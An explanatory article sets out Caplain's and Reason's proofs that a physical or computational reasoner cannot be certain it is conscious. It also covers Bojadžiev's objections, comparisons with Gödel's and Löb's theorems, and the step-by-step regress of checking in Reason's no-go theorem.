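# Can a physical computer be certain that it is conscious? The impossibility proofs and the objections to them

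## What the proofs claim and the ideas they use

The mind–body problem is the question of how conscious experience relates to the physical world, especially the brain. Physicalists hold that the physical facts settle all the facts about the mind. Since 1995 two authors have tried to refute this view by proof. Gilbert Caplain, of the French engineering school ENPC, argued that consciousness cannot be a kind of computation. Catherine M. Reason, an independent researcher in London, extended his argument from computers to all physical systems. Both start from certainty, holding that a person can be absolutely certain of being conscious and that a machine or a physical system could not be.

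The argument in its general form takes three lines:

1. No physical system that reasons as humans do can be certain that it is conscious.
2. Humans can be certain that they are conscious.
3. So humans are not purely physical systems.

Line 3 follows from the other two, so any dispute has to be about lines 1 and 2. The proofs are meant to establish line 1. *A No-Go Theorem for the Mind–Body Problem* (Reason 2019) derives it from a much broader theorem, that no physical system with humanlike reasoning can be unconditionally certain of any proposition. Roughly, any physical process that produces an answer might be faulty, and so might the process that checks it, and so on without end. This reasoning isn't specific to consciousness, so on the 2019 proof a physical reasoner could not be certain that two and two make four either. Consciousness comes in at line 2, as the one thing people do seem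 able to be certain of.

### Being conscious, being certain of it, and saying so

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a computer is not conscious, that it cannot be certain it is conscious, and that it cannot say it is conscious.

Reason's theorem is about certainty, so it allows that a computer could have experiences it cannot be certain of. A mouse, for example, presumably feels pain without ever having established anything with certainty. Concluding that a computer is not conscious requires a further premise, that whatever is conscious can be certain of it. Caplain supplied this premise. In a passage quoted in *Is Consciousness not a Computational Property?* (Bojadžiev 2000) from a reprint of the argument, Caplain claims that any being whose consciousness is active at some moment can know for sure, at that moment, that a conscious impression is there. Reason's own definition is weaker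 and attributes this ability only to "at least some conscious beings". Her later paper with K. Shah, published in 2021, makes the ability part of the definition. It counts a system as conscious only if it can both reason as humans do and be certain of its own experience, according to *Reason's No-Go Theorem against Materialism/Supervenience*, an entry on the website of Closer To Truth, a broadcast series about science and philosophy. Most animals would then not be conscious, but only because of how the word is defined.

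Anyone can program a machine to print "Yes" when a user types "Are you certainly conscious?" Reason grants this, and replies that such a machine would not be reasoning as humans do, so the theorem does not cover it. Yet the 2021 paper, as Closer To Truth quotes it, also claims that no external device could record a physical system with humanlike reasoning asserting "I am self-certain". If asserting means producing the words, this looks false, since a physical system that reasons well could still lie or read from a script. If it means reporting a soundly reached conclusion, the claim is more plausible but adds little to the claim about certainty.

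### Self-certainty

Reason calls the capacity at issue self-certainty. It is the ability to establish with absolute certainty, without further assumptions, that one is conscious in some way. The idea comes from Descartes' cogito, the argument that a thinker cannot doubt its own existence while thinking. Reason attaches two conditions to self-certainty.

Condition 1 requires certainty that leaves no possibility of error and rests on no other assumptions. Reason illustrates this with a case from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which an expert mathematician learns that he may have taken a drug that destroys the capacity for mathematical reasoning. Chalmers suggests that the mathematician could recover his confidence by refusing to consider such questions. Even if he could, his confidence would then depend on an assumption, so Reason does not count it as certainty of this kind. She also says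 that her 2019 argument does not stop a physical system from being *reasonably* certain that it is conscious. A computer could therefore be right about its own consciousness, and have good grounds, without contradicting the theorem.

Condition 2 concerns what the certainty is about, and it does not require the conscious state to have any particular property. Someone in a lucid dream (one the sleeper knows is a dream) may be wrong about nearly everything around them and still be self-certain, so long as they can verify that they are in some conscious state. Reason also allows the wording "I have at least the illusion of being conscious". A later version of the proof, in *A Formalizable Proof of the No-Supervenience Theorem* (Reason, 2023), uses the proposition "I am not currently in a dreamless sleep".

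So self-certainty is a claim with very little content that must meet a very high standard. Having so little content makes it easier to believe that humans have self-certainty, and it also answers objections of the form "that is not what consciousness is". Condition 1 sets the high standard, which makes self-certainty hard for anything to have.

### Supervenience

Facts of one kind supervene on facts of another if two things can't differ in the first without also differing in the second. For example, the total on a supermarket bill supervenes on the entries, because two shoppers who buy the same items in the same quantities at the same prices, with the same discounts and taxes, must have the same total. The entries don't supervene on the total, since two different baskets can both come to £20.

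In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, Butterfield (2011) describes supervenience as one family of properties determining another, and notes that philosophers widely consider it weaker than reduction. He takes reduction to mean deducing one theory from another using explicit definitions that link their vocabularies. A physicalist can therefore say that pain supervenes on the brain's state without having a definition of pain in terms of neurons.

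Reason uses this relation to define physicalism. Her Principle of Physicalism is the premise that every mental process supervenes on some physical process or set of processes. This premise is widely held, because many people who reject reduction still accept supervenience. Researchers who study machine consciousness often start from a similar assumption. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report from Google DeepMind and several universities, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) accept that experience supervenes on a system's organisation and then ask how detailed a description of that organisation must be to capture what matters. If Reason were right, their assumption would fail for at least one human mental capacity.

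### Functions and the processes that perform them

Reason uses "function" in the mathematical sense, to mean an abstract mapping from one set to another. A smoke alarm, for example, is supposed to perform the function that maps smoke to noise and no smoke to silence. The alarm itself is a physical process, which Reason defines as anything that exists objectively and can change over time. Unlike the mapping, the alarm can break. A flat battery leaves it silent even when there is smoke, and an electrician could wire it backwards, so that it sounded in clean air and fell silent in a fire.

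Reason treats thinking in the same way. When a system asks itself whether a proposition is true, TRUE should lead to YES and UNTRUE to NO. This mapping is the evidence function, and the YES or NO state the system ends up in is the evidence state. She argues that, given physicalism, some physical process has to perform the mapping, as the alarm does for smoke.

But an evidence state does not show what process produced it. For example, a smoke alarm is equally silent whether it is working in clean air or broken in a fire. Reason's regress of checks starts from this fact.

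### Two kinds of possibility

A claim is epistemically possible for someone if they cannot rule it out on the evidence they have. It is metaphysically possible if it could really have been the case, whatever anyone knows. For example, someone who has not worked out whether 1,001 is prime may fairly say that it might be, so it is epistemically possible for them that 1,001 is prime. But this is not metaphysically possible, because 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13 and could not have been otherwise.

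The two come apart in the other direction as well. A woman sitting in a cinema could have stayed at home that evening, so her being at home was metaphysically possible. For ordinary purposes it is not epistemically possible for her, because she can see where she is. (Logicians often write "alethic" where this text has "metaphysical".)

Reason calls a possible world "epistemically available" to a system if the system cannot rule out, on its present evidence, that it is in that world. To be certain of a proposition, the system must correctly decide that its evidence state for that proposition is not wrong in any available world.

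The alarm could have come off the production line with a fault. This is a metaphysical possibility, and it always remains true, even of a perfectly good alarm. The alarm may also be faulty *for all the householder knows*. This is an epistemic possibility, and a good test can weaken or remove it by everyday standards. An argument that moves from "the process behind this belief could have failed" to "for all the thinker knows, it has failed" needs a further premise linking the two, and several of the objections to the proofs concern that step. Reason says in the 2023 paper that the theorem is hard to formalise because the proof relies on both kinds of possibility.

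### What a no-go theorem can do

Reason presents her result as a no-go theorem, a term she takes from physics for a proof that nothing satisfying a given list of assumptions can have a certain feature. Her models are the no-go theorems of quantum mechanics, including the one John Bell published in 1964. Bell showed, roughly, that no theory can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics if it gives particles definite properties in advance of measurement and also forbids influences that travel faster than light.

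Such a theorem is attractive because it covers many theories at once. Neither Bell, with rival theories, nor Reason, with theories of the brain, had to examine them one at a time. Reason argues that a definition a philosopher would find vague may suit a mathematician very well, since a result about a broadly defined class holds for every member of it.

The weakness of a no-go theorem is that it shows that certain claims cannot all be true without showing which one to reject. Bell's theorem, for example, does not rule out David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, which keeps definite properties and accepts faster-than-light influence. Reason's combination includes the Principle of Physicalism, the soundness and consistency of human reasoning, a premise about the fallibility of physical processes that nobody has examined, and human self-certainty. She rejects physicalism. A physicalist who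 accepted every step of her proof could instead reject self-certainty and hold that people are extremely sure they are conscious, but not absolutely certain without any assumptions. Reason concedes that the theorem cannot exclude this, and writes that whether humans are self-certain is an empirical question. Others will question the fallibility premise or how the proof uses it.

### From 1995 to the present

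Caplain's paper appeared in November 1995 in *Mind &lt;&gt; Computer*, a special issue of *Informatica* whose editors sided openly with the critics of "strong AI", broadly the view that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. They summarised the paper as an argument that the mind cannot be computationally modelled. Caplain's abstract, as printed in Mathesis Universalis (1998), is more careful. It is only about consciousness, and he concludes that the result "merely leads to some kind of weak dualism". Damjan Bojadžiev, a researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute who had also written for the special issue, published a three-page critique in *Informatica* in 2000. He called the argument inconclusive and observed that it did not depend on anything specific to automata. Caplain replied in the same volume.

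Reason's 2016 paper, *Consciousness is Not a Physically Provable Property*, generalised the argument from computational properties to all physical ones. She later named two weaknesses in it. She had tacitly assumed that the relevant mental processes can all be represented as functions, and she had relied on human self-certainty, which many philosophers and cognitive scientists do not accept. In the 2019 paper she addressed both by stating the assumption about functions openly and separating the theorem about physical systems from the claim about humans.

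She and Shah published *Conscious Macrostates Do Not Supervene on Physical Microstates* in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2021. The version in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, followed as a preprint in 2023. It cites work from 2024, so she has revised it since. In the preprint, she restricts the theorem to *theories* of physical systems and extends it from certainty to any quantifiable degree of confidence in an empirical proposition. Her 2024 paper in the same journal applies the result to particular theories of consciousness. Closer To Truth reports that she finds those of Chalmers, Max Velmans, Galen Strawson and Keith Frankish "ruled out in their current form".

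Few philosophers have taken up Reason's proof. She writes in the 2023 paper that she asked philosophers to submit responses for publication and that none was willing. Chalmers and David Papineau, both prominent philosophers of mind, sent objections to her privately, but these are public only in her paraphrase, along with her answers. She lists recent arguments by Gao, Kim and List as similar to hers but not equivalent, which is evidence of interest in similar questions more than of anyone adopting her proof. The Closer To Truth entry explains the theorem at length but does not test it. Reason attributes the reluctance to decades of work invested in physicalism, a field that does not expect definitive results, and an unfamiliar method of proof. The philosophers she wrote to may also have rejected a premise and seen no need to say so in print.

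## Caplain's argument that a machine's records cannot vouch for themselves

Suppose the last line of a notebook reads "Everything written in this notebook is true". The line gives a reader no reason to trust the notebook, because a notebook full of mistakes could end the same way. The reader would have to check the entries against the things they describe. In his *Informatica* paper, Caplain applies this reasoning to a computer's memory. He argues that a conscious computer would have to learn from its own records that those records are true, and that no computer can do this.

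### Knowledge and reflexivity

Caplain uses "knowledge" in a strong sense, in which a person knows something only if they believe it, it is true, and they are in a conscious state that validly guarantees its truth. He grants that nobody can prove that people have such knowledge, since any proof would have to start from things its author already knew. For the same reason, nobody can refute an absolute sceptic, who denies that anyone can know anything for sure. Caplain addresses his argument only to people who do not hold this view.

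Caplain uses "reflexivity" for a conscious mind's ability to check its own knowledge. A being that knows it is having some conscious impression can tell that this is knowledge and not just belief. He finds this ability paradoxical because people are rightly sure of certain basic truths without a clear idea of how they came to know them. His examples are that one exists, that an external world exists, and that the senses can give some picture of that world. The last two claims go far beyond self-certainty, and a reader could accept the cogito and reject both.

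Knowledge in this sense does not have to be put into words or be in mind at the time. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France still knows it while thinking about something else. Caplain describes such knowledge as recorded in consciousness with a "certainty label" attached, ready for recall. People sometimes attach the label to a false belief, which he attributes to inattention. He holds that a conscious being can in principle always detect whether one of its beliefs is justified.

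### The argument in Caplain's notation

An automaton, for Caplain, is a physical system whose operations consist entirely of computation, in a broad sense that covers collecting, processing and recording information. He uses three symbols:

- I is a method of recording information in an automaton A, such as storing it in a particular part of memory or attaching a label to it.
- Σ(A,I) is the set of everything A records by method I.
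- T(A,I) is the statement "All statements in Σ(A,I) are true".

For example, a warehouse computer might mark some entries in its stock list as "verified". Here I is the marking, Σ(A,I) is the set of marked entries, and T(A,I) is the statement that every marked entry is true. The computer could mark T(A,I) itself as verified. If another marked entry lists 40 crates of oranges but the warehouse holds 35, that entry is false, and so T(A,I) is false too.

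An inspector could establish T(A,I) by studying the software and counting the crates. Caplain accepts that someone might build an automaton that records only truths, and that an observer might confirm this. But the observer would have to examine the automaton, the recording method and the part of the world the records describe. Finding T(A,I) among the records would not alone guarantee to any conscious being that T(A,I) is true. Caplain calls this the principle of cognitive separation.

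Now suppose that E is a conscious automaton. Caplain derives three conditions that it would have to meet:

1. **Condition 1.** E has some recording method C that picks out exactly what E knows for sure. C is the physical form of the certainty label.
2. **Condition 2.** T(E,C) belongs to Σ(E,C). E knows for sure that whatever it knows for sure is true, and E records whatever it knows for sure through C.
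3. **Condition 3.** The presence of T(E,C) in Σ(E,C) is enough to guarantee to E that T(E,C) is true.

To support condition 3, the surprising one, Caplain considers how else E might establish T(E,C). E could inspect its own structure, as the inspector does with the warehouse computer, and infer that C records only truths. But E would then rely on its own principles of observation and inference, and would need to know that they were valid. By condition 1, those principles would already have to be in Σ(E,C), with their validity guaranteed before the inspection began. Caplain rejects this route as circular, because E would need to know T(E,C) in order to infer it, and concludes that the recording of T(E,C) has to be sufficient by itself.

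The principle of cognitive separation rules this out. It covers every automaton and every conscious observer, including the case where E observes its own records, so E would have to meet condition 3 but could not. Caplain infers that no automaton can be reflexive. Since he takes every conscious being to be reflexive, he concludes that no automaton can be conscious.

Caplain concludes only that the principles of physics and cybernetics known in 1995 cannot fully account for conscious phenomena, a view he calls "weak dualism". He allows that building and programming a machine might lead to consciousness, as the growth of a brain before birth does. The consciousness would then have emerged "in connection to" the automaton, without being contained in its computation. Reason (2016), in *Consciousness is Not a Physically Provable Property*, recast the clash as a result about certainty.

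### Bojadžiev's objections and Caplain's replies

Bojadžiev objected that Caplain reaches condition 3 only by elimination. Caplain shows that self-inspection fails and concludes that recording must succeed, without showing how it could. But ruling out self-inspection does not establish recording, because the guarantee of T(E,C) might come from something else, or E might have no guarantee at all. Bojadžiev suggests that automata might be in much the same position as humans, who settle for the simplest explanations and revise them when they have to.

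In his reply to Bojadžiev, Caplain rejects this picture of humans. He writes that people have a fully sufficient guarantee of self-evident truths and that there is nothing tentative about accepting them. He thinks the only alternative is absolute scepticism, on which nobody can prove anything. This overlooks the common view that people know a great deal by ordinary standards of evidence, without having guarantees that exclude every possible error.

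Bojadžiev also objected that E comes to know T(E,C) in the same way as anything else it knows, by recording it through C, so condition 3 adds nothing. Caplain admitted that his paper had been unclear here. He explained that C is only a candidate for the certainty label until E has justified T(E,C). After that, recording any other statement through C expresses E's certainty of it. T(E,C) cannot become certain this way, because recording a statement through C does not express certainty until T(E,C) is justified. The clarification makes condition 3 look stranger, as Caplain intends, but he still supports it by arguing that every alternative would be circular.

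Bojadžiev suggested one way that recording T(E,C) might be enough, comparing it to a person who says "I can speak" and makes the sentence true by saying it. Caplain answered that listeners would learn just as much from hearing "To be or not to be", and that the device might not know that it can speak. The comparison is also weak because one false record anywhere in Σ(E,C) makes T(E,C) false, whereas nothing else a device utters can make "I can speak" false as it says it.

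Bojadžiev also objects that the argument makes no use of what defines an automaton, such as a fixed number of internal states or fixed rules for moving between them, so it should apply to any being that records information, including a human. Caplain's reply does not address this. To apply the argument to humans, let C be whatever marks the things a person is certain of. People can't check their own principles of reasoning without using them, so self-inspection is as circular for a person as for a machine. If the marking cannot supply the guarantee either, humans lack knowledge in Caplain's sense. Caplain's 1995 paper avoids this result by stating that cognitive separation "does not extend to consciousness", so the difference between people and machines depends entirely on that exemption.

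Bojadžiev found the exemption suspicious because stipulating the principle only for automata seemed to decide the outcome in advance. He added that the exemption could cover everything a conscious being records, or only what it records about its own consciousness. He thought Caplain meant the broad version but had supported only the narrow one.

Caplain replied that even the narrow version is not obvious. He argued that having an experience is different from being certain of having it, and that the step from one to the other is a remarkable fact about consciousness that needs explaining. But this makes the exemption harder to defend, because someone then has to show that conscious beings do take that step. Caplain's main reason for saying they do is again that the alternative is absolute scepticism.

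Notebooks and stock lists show that *some* recording methods let in falsehoods, but this may not be enough to support the principle for C. If C meets condition 1, Σ(E,C) contains only things that E knows, and T(E,C) must be true because nobody can know a falsehood. The principle can still apply if it means that E cannot rule out, from its records, that C is a faulty method that does not meet condition 1. This reading fits Caplain's remark that C begins as a mere candidate, and it makes the principle a claim about epistemic possibility, which does not require C to be capable of error in fact.

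Bojadžiev's remaining objection concerns machines that keep records about themselves. If an automaton's records are all about the automaton, an inspector no longer has to look at the outside world, and if a recording method's records are all about the method, the inspector can look at the method alone. Bojadžiev concedes that this doesn't make the records true, just as a man who talks only about himself may still be lying. But he thinks someone could construct a method that records only truths about itself, much as consciousness registers its own activity. Caplain agrees that such a method is possible and would be truthful, but he replies that its records would not contain their own validation.

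A small example suggests that each of them is partly right. Take a log whose only entry is "This log contains at least one entry". Anyone who can read the entry can see that it is true without checking anything else. This contradicts Caplain's looser statement of his principle, that no recording in an automaton can contain a sufficient validation of itself. It does not contradict his official principle, which concerns only what the presence of T(A,I) can guarantee. The example also gives little support to the claim that a machine can be certain it is conscious. A program with no experiences could store the entry "There is a conscious impression here", so the entry's presence in the log does not make it true.

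### Formal systems that assert their own soundness

T(E,C) resembles a statement that logicians have studied closely. A formal system S is a set of axioms and rules of proof precise enough that a computer could check any proof in it. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so that a system of arithmetic can contain statements about its own proofs. S ⊢ φ means that S proves φ, and Prov(φ) is the arithmetical sentence expressing this.

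Ordinary arithmetic has no formula for "is true" that covers all of its own sentences, so S cannot state its soundness in one line, as T(E,C) does. Logicians use a separate sentence for each φ instead:

Prov(φ) → φ

In words, if S proves φ, then φ. A single sentence, Con(S), states that S is consistent. It is short for ¬Prov(0=1), "S does not prove that 0 equals 1".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to any consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic:

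If S is consistent, then S ⊬ Con(S).

Such a system cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove its own soundness either. Suppose S proved every sentence of the form Prov(φ) → φ, including Prov(0=1) → 0=1. Since S also proves that 0 does not equal 1, it would prove ¬Prov(0=1), which is Con(S). By Gödel's theorem, S would then be inconsistent.

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

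If S ⊢ Prov(φ) → φ, then S ⊢ φ.

S can prove Prov(φ) → φ, the statement that φ is true if S proves it, only when S also proves φ. This theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose S proves Prov(φ) → φ but does not prove φ. Then adding ¬φ to S gives a consistent system. This larger system proves ¬Prov(φ), which follows from ¬φ and Prov(φ) → φ. But ¬Prov(φ) states that S does not prove φ, which is equivalent to the larger system being consistent. The larger system would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

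A system can still prove truths. Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, proves, for example, that there are infinitely many primes. If it is consistent, it cannot prove that its proofs are sound, but that doesn't make mathematicians doubt the theorem about primes.

Adding the missing statement as an axiom doesn't remove the limit. The system S + Con(S) proves that S is consistent, but not that S + Con(S) is. In his own contribution to the 1995 special issue, Bojadžiev considered a sentence that states the consistency of the system produced by adding it. He noted that adding such a sentence to a system of the usual strength leads to contradiction.

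*A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) describes weaker systems that include an axiom stating their own consistency and still remain consistent. Some of them can prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two have a product, and the axiom covers only a restricted style of proof called semantic tableaux. In others, the axiom covers ordinary proofs, but the system can't even prove that every number has a next one. Roughly, Gödel's theorem doesn't rule these systems out because they are too weak to carry out his reasoning about their own proofs.

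Willard's systems illustrate cognitive separation. Each proves its own consistency in one line by citing an axiom, and an inconsistent system could do the same. Willard has to show from outside the system that the axiom is true. Even then, the axiom establishes less than T(E,C), since a consistent system may still prove falsehoods.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern which sentences a system can prove, while Caplain's principle concerns what a record can guarantee once it exists. A strong, consistent formal system cannot contain a proof of its own soundness, but Caplain's automaton can record T(E,C) at condition 2, and the difficulty arises only at condition 3. The theorems also apply only to systems that contain arithmetic and all the logical consequences of their axioms. A warehouse computer's stock list meets neither requirement, and its entries come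 from scanners and staff as well as from deduction. Gödel's theorem therefore neither proves cognitive separation nor follows from it.

Research on idealised machines that know arithmetic and reason about their own knowledge comes closer to Caplain's case. The counterpart of T(E,C) in such a machine is the knowledge that whatever it knows is true. If the machine also knew exactly which program generates its knowledge, Löb's reasoning would apply and it would "know" every sentence, including false ones. It can have either piece of knowledge without the other. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) constructed a machine that knows its own program but does not know that all its knowledge is true, although it is. He contrasts this with an earlier result by the logician Timothy Carlson, who showed that a truthful machine can know that its knowledge is true and that it runs on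 some program, without knowing which one.

Carlson's result exposes a gap in Caplain's derivation of condition 2. Caplain starts from E's knowledge that whatever it knows for sure is true. He then replaces "whatever it knows for sure" with "whatever is in Σ(E,C)", because by condition 1 these are the same. But the replacement is valid only if E knows that they are the same. Someone can know that the tallest player scored without knowing that Ann scored, even though Ann is the tallest player. Similarly, Carlson's machine knows that its knowledge is true but cannot identify the program that generates that knowledge.

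Caplain could add the assumption that E knows what C is. Condition 2 would then lead to a contradiction, by Löb's theorem, for an ideal reasoner whose certainties are exactly the output of a program it has identified, and Caplain would not need cognitive separation. But the contradiction would show only that no such reasoner can have both pieces of self-knowledge, and the reasoner could still be conscious. Bojadžiev argued in 1995 that such limits apply equally to minds and computers.

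The comparison also casts doubt on whether a conscious being needs T(E,C). The minimal knowledge that Caplain ascribes to every conscious being is a single fact, that there is a conscious impression, whereas T(E,C) is a general claim about everything the being is certain of. If a formal system S proves φ, then by elementary logic it also proves Prov(φ) → φ for that one φ, but it still cannot prove the general claim. The single sentence adds no support for φ, since S derives it from φ, but it shows that a system can have the self-check for one truth without having it for all of them. To rule out a conscious automaton, Caplain would have to show that a being cannot be certain of one present experience unless it is also certain that all its certainties are true.

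## The regress of checking: Reason's proof step by step

Caplain asked what a machine's records can guarantee. Reason argued that a machine could never finish checking the processes that produce its answers. In *A Theoretical Solution of the Mind-Body Problem*, Reason (2017) describes the argument as Descartes' evil demon applied to introspection. In the modern version of the demon, a brain kept alive in a vat and fed the right signals has the same experiences as a brain in a head, so it cannot tell from experience alone which it is. Similarly, a machine that introspects and gets the answer "conscious" might have got it from a sound process or a broken one.

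### Argument A on one machine

The 2016 version, which Reason calls Argument A, concerns a computing machine M that faces the question "Am I conscious?" The variable E is 1 if conscious experience is present in M and 0 if it is not. X is M's answer, YES or NO, where NO also covers the case in which M cannot tell. A computation P takes M from one to the other:

X = P(E)

Take a robot with a green lamp on its chest, and suppose for the sake of argument that consciousness makes some physical difference inside the robot that a circuit can respond to. The designers want the circuit P to light the lamp when E = 1 and leave it dark when E = 0. A lit lamp stands for YES. With two possible inputs and two possible outputs, there are exactly four ways for a circuit to behave:

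| Circuit | Answer when E = 1 | Answer when E = 0 | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | YES | NO | None |
| Stuck on YES | YES | YES | Wrong when the robot is not conscious |
| Stuck on NO | NO | NO | Wrong when the robot is conscious |
| Reversed | NO | YES | Always wrong |

The two values of E and the four circuits make eight arrangements. The lamp is lit in four of them, and in two of those four the robot is not conscious, so a lit lamp does not prove that the robot is conscious. Reason makes this point with a single faulty computation, BadP, which answers YES when E = 0. BadP could be either the circuit stuck on YES or the reversed circuit in the table.

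The robot therefore needs to know which circuit it has. A second computation, P', takes P as its input and answers YES if P is accurate:

X' = P'(P)

P' has to be a computation because of Reason's Principle F, the premise that every human mental process supervenes on some computational process. She gives this reason in the preprint but not in the journal version. The argument needs it, because a robot that could inspect P without computation could end the regress there.

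But P' can go wrong in the same four ways as P, and so can a circuit P'' that inspects P'. The table below counts the arrangements in which every circuit outputs YES.

| Circuits in use | Possible arrangements | All answers YES | All answers YES but E = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| P and P' | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| P, P' and P'' | 128 | 16 | 8 |

Each checker can have faults of its own, and the robot is not conscious in half of the arrangements that fit its evidence, however many checkers it adds.

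These counts are not probabilities, because real faults are not all equally likely. Suppose each circuit independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck on YES and otherwise works. If the robot is not conscious, P will output YES once in 1,000 cases, P and P' will both output YES once in a million, and all three circuits will once in a billion. An engineer would stop adding circuits there. But the robot still lacks self-certainty, because the chance never reaches zero and the calculation depends on the assumed figure of 1 in 1,000.

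Using P to check itself does not help either, because a circuit stuck on YES will also output YES when checking itself. Reason notes that the argument still applies if P and P' are the same process, since the same process can give a different output for a different input.

Argument A shows only that the robot's answer might be wrong. A robot with a working circuit could still light its lamp, be right, and never doubt its answer. To rule out certainty, Reason assumes that M can reason deductively as well as a human can and that it is "honest", meaning that no built-in bias stops it from following ordinary rules of inference. M can then work through Argument A and conclude that it can never be certain. This holds even if M doesn't believe that it is a computer, as long as it can't rule that out.

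### From computations to physical processes

The step to physical systems in general is short. Reason replaces "computation" with "physical process" and writes

X = O(P)

where O is the effect that process P has on the answer X. P might now be a group of neurons that does nothing resembling a calculation. Principle F becomes Principle F', which she later renamed the Principle of Physicalism, and the checks run as before.

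She then remarks that "even the qualifier 'physical' is redundant". On this version, the argument applies to any process between consciousness and the answer, so an immaterial soul that had to work out whether it was conscious would face the same regress. Humans avoid it only if their consciousness determines the answer directly. Reason adds in a footnote that even this is not enough, since consciousness would also have to determine directly *that* it determines the answer.

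In 2019 she instead distinguished between objectively and subjectively real processes. A physical process is objectively real, so there is a fact, independent of anyone's experience, about whether it is working or reversed. The regress comes from having to find out that fact. Reason argues that a process which is real only subjectively avoids the regress because there is no such fact to find out. But this works only if a subjective process can never go wrong without its owner noticing, which she does not prove. Her exemption for subjective processes serves the same purpose as Caplain's exemption of consciousness from cognitive separation, and a critic could ask what justifies either exemption.

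### The premises of the 2019 proof

The 2019 version, Proof A, starts from the Principle of Physicalism and two assumptions about human reasoning:

- **Assumption 1.** There exists a physical system M that supports the properties of H.
- **Assumption 2.** H is in principle both sound and consistent.

H stands for whatever system of reasoning humans use. A no-go theorem in physics starts from a theory's written axioms, but nobody has written down the axioms of human thought, so Reason names the system without describing it. She requires only that H include arithmetic, classical logic and reasoning about possibility and certainty. H might be one formal system, several that people use in different contexts, or no formal system at all. She takes no side on the Lucas–Penrose thesis, the claim by philosopher J. R. Lucas and physicist Roger Penrose that no formal system captures human reasoning.

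Reasoning that is "sound in principle" can still include mistakes. Someone may add up a restaurant bill incorrectly, but nothing about human reasoning prevents them from finding the error later. Reason compares individual people to noisy theorem-provers, which make random errors but not systematic ones.

Assumption 1 is best read as a supposition. A dualist may believe that no purely physical system reasons as humans do, but can still accept the theorem, because it concerns what such a system could not do if one existed. Physicalists believe that they are such systems themselves.

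The last premise is the Axiom of Fallibility. If someone selects a physical process arbitrarily and nobody has determined its properties, nobody can be certain whether it will perform a given function. Reason compares this to drawing a pebble from a bag of differently coloured pebbles. Nobody can know the pebble's colour without examining it in some way.

Put like this, the axiom is hard to dispute. It covers only processes about which nobody has found anything out, and it allows that looking at the pebble settles its colour. The regress starts when the looking is itself a physical process, which needs checking in the same way. It is less obvious that the axiom applies to a thinker's own thinking. Someone who uses a process all day with good results has presumably found out something about it, although any conclusion drawn from those results would also be the output of some process.

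In *A Theoretical Limit to Physicalism*, Reason (2018) explains the axiom by contrasting a machine with the formal system it is supposed to carry out. The formal system is an abstraction and cannot break down. A machine might carry it out perfectly and still be unable to be certain that it does. She compares the machine to a nineteenth-century mathematician, who could not rule out that Fermat's last theorem was false, even though it is true in every possible world. She also denies that her theorem depends on Gödel's, because his theorems concern what formal systems can prove, whereas her axiom concerns whether a physical object is behaving like the formal system.

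### The four milestones

Reason marks the stages of the proof as milestones. The first three set up the problem in terms of three mappings.

**Milestone 1** says that any mental process equivalent to correctly answering a YES/NO question is a function of the form φ:

φ: TRUE → YES, UNTRUE → NO

The evidence function, K = φ(T), maps a proposition's truth value T to an evidence state K. It covers even thoughts that do not look like answers, because thinking "it is raining" is equivalent to answering YES to "Is it raining?"

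**Milestone 2** says that when a physical system performs such a function, some physical process P performs a mapping π between states of the system:

π: TRUE → K<sub>T</sub>, not TRUE → nonK<sub>T</sub>

For the robot, K<sub>T</sub> is the lit lamp and nonK<sub>T</sub> is the dark lamp. These have to be different states, or the lamp would not indicate an answer.

**Milestone 3** introduces the opposite mapping, ρ, and a process R that performs it:

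ρ: TRUE → nonK<sub>T</sub>, not TRUE → K<sub>T</sub>

Anyone who can build P can build R by adding a component that swaps the two values, as in the robot's reversed circuit. Milestone 3 therefore shows that a reversed process is possible, but not that any particular system contains one. The circuits stuck on YES and NO perform neither π nor ρ, so ruling out R would not establish that the robot's circuit works. These additional faults don't weaken the proof, because they only give the robot more to rule out.

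Reason describes the reversed process, R, in two ways. In the first, a lit lamp produced by R means NO, and the robot has to know which code is in use. In the second, a lit lamp always means YES, and R is inaccurate. The rest of the proof uses the second description.

M is now in state K<sub>T</sub>. By the Axiom of Fallibility, it cannot be certain whether P, R or something else produced that state unless it ascertains some property of the process. M could examine the process directly ("Does this process have the properties of P?") or compare the states at either end ("Does this process map T on to K?"). Both are YES/NO questions, so by Milestones 1 and 2 some further physical process P' must answer whichever one M uses. By Milestone 3, P' has a possible reversed twin, R'.

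**Milestone 4** is the conclusion. For any YES/NO question, a physical process that answers it wrongly can exist, so a physical system with humanlike reasoning can deduce that it can never be certain its answer is correct. This includes questions whose honest answer is "maybe", because Reason rewords them as "Can M be certain that p is certainly true?", and "maybe" then counts as NO.

The proof covers only physical systems, but M cannot escape it merely by doubting that it is physical. M would have to be certain that it is *not* physical. "Can M be certain that M is not a physical system?" is another YES/NO question, and if M is physical, it has to answer that question through a physical process.

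Reason also gives a verbal version in two parts, which she names Castor and Pollux after the twins of Greek myth. Castor says that the correctness of any evidence function raises a new question, and that answering it requires a new evidence function. Pollux applies Castor to that new function, and then to the next. She compresses both into two sentences, the Gemini couplet:

1. By the Principle of Physicalism, some physical process must perform any evidence function.
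2. By the Axiom of Fallibility, some evidence function must determine whether any physical process is correct.

Each sentence makes it necessary to apply the other. The second goes slightly beyond the axiom it cites. The axiom is that M cannot be certain about an unexamined process. The second sentence adds a separate premise, that M must be certain about the process to be certain of the answer.

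In the Münchhausen trilemma, a chain of justification seems to have only three options. It can go on forever, run in a circle, or stop at something nobody has justified. Reason likens her regress to this trilemma and rules out the last two options, leaving only the endless chain. She rules out stopping with Condition 1, which forbids self-certainty from resting on further assumptions. She rules out the circle with what she later calls the certainty lemma. If M relies on a process X\* to establish that X works, then X\* cannot be X, because X depends on X\* and not the other way round.

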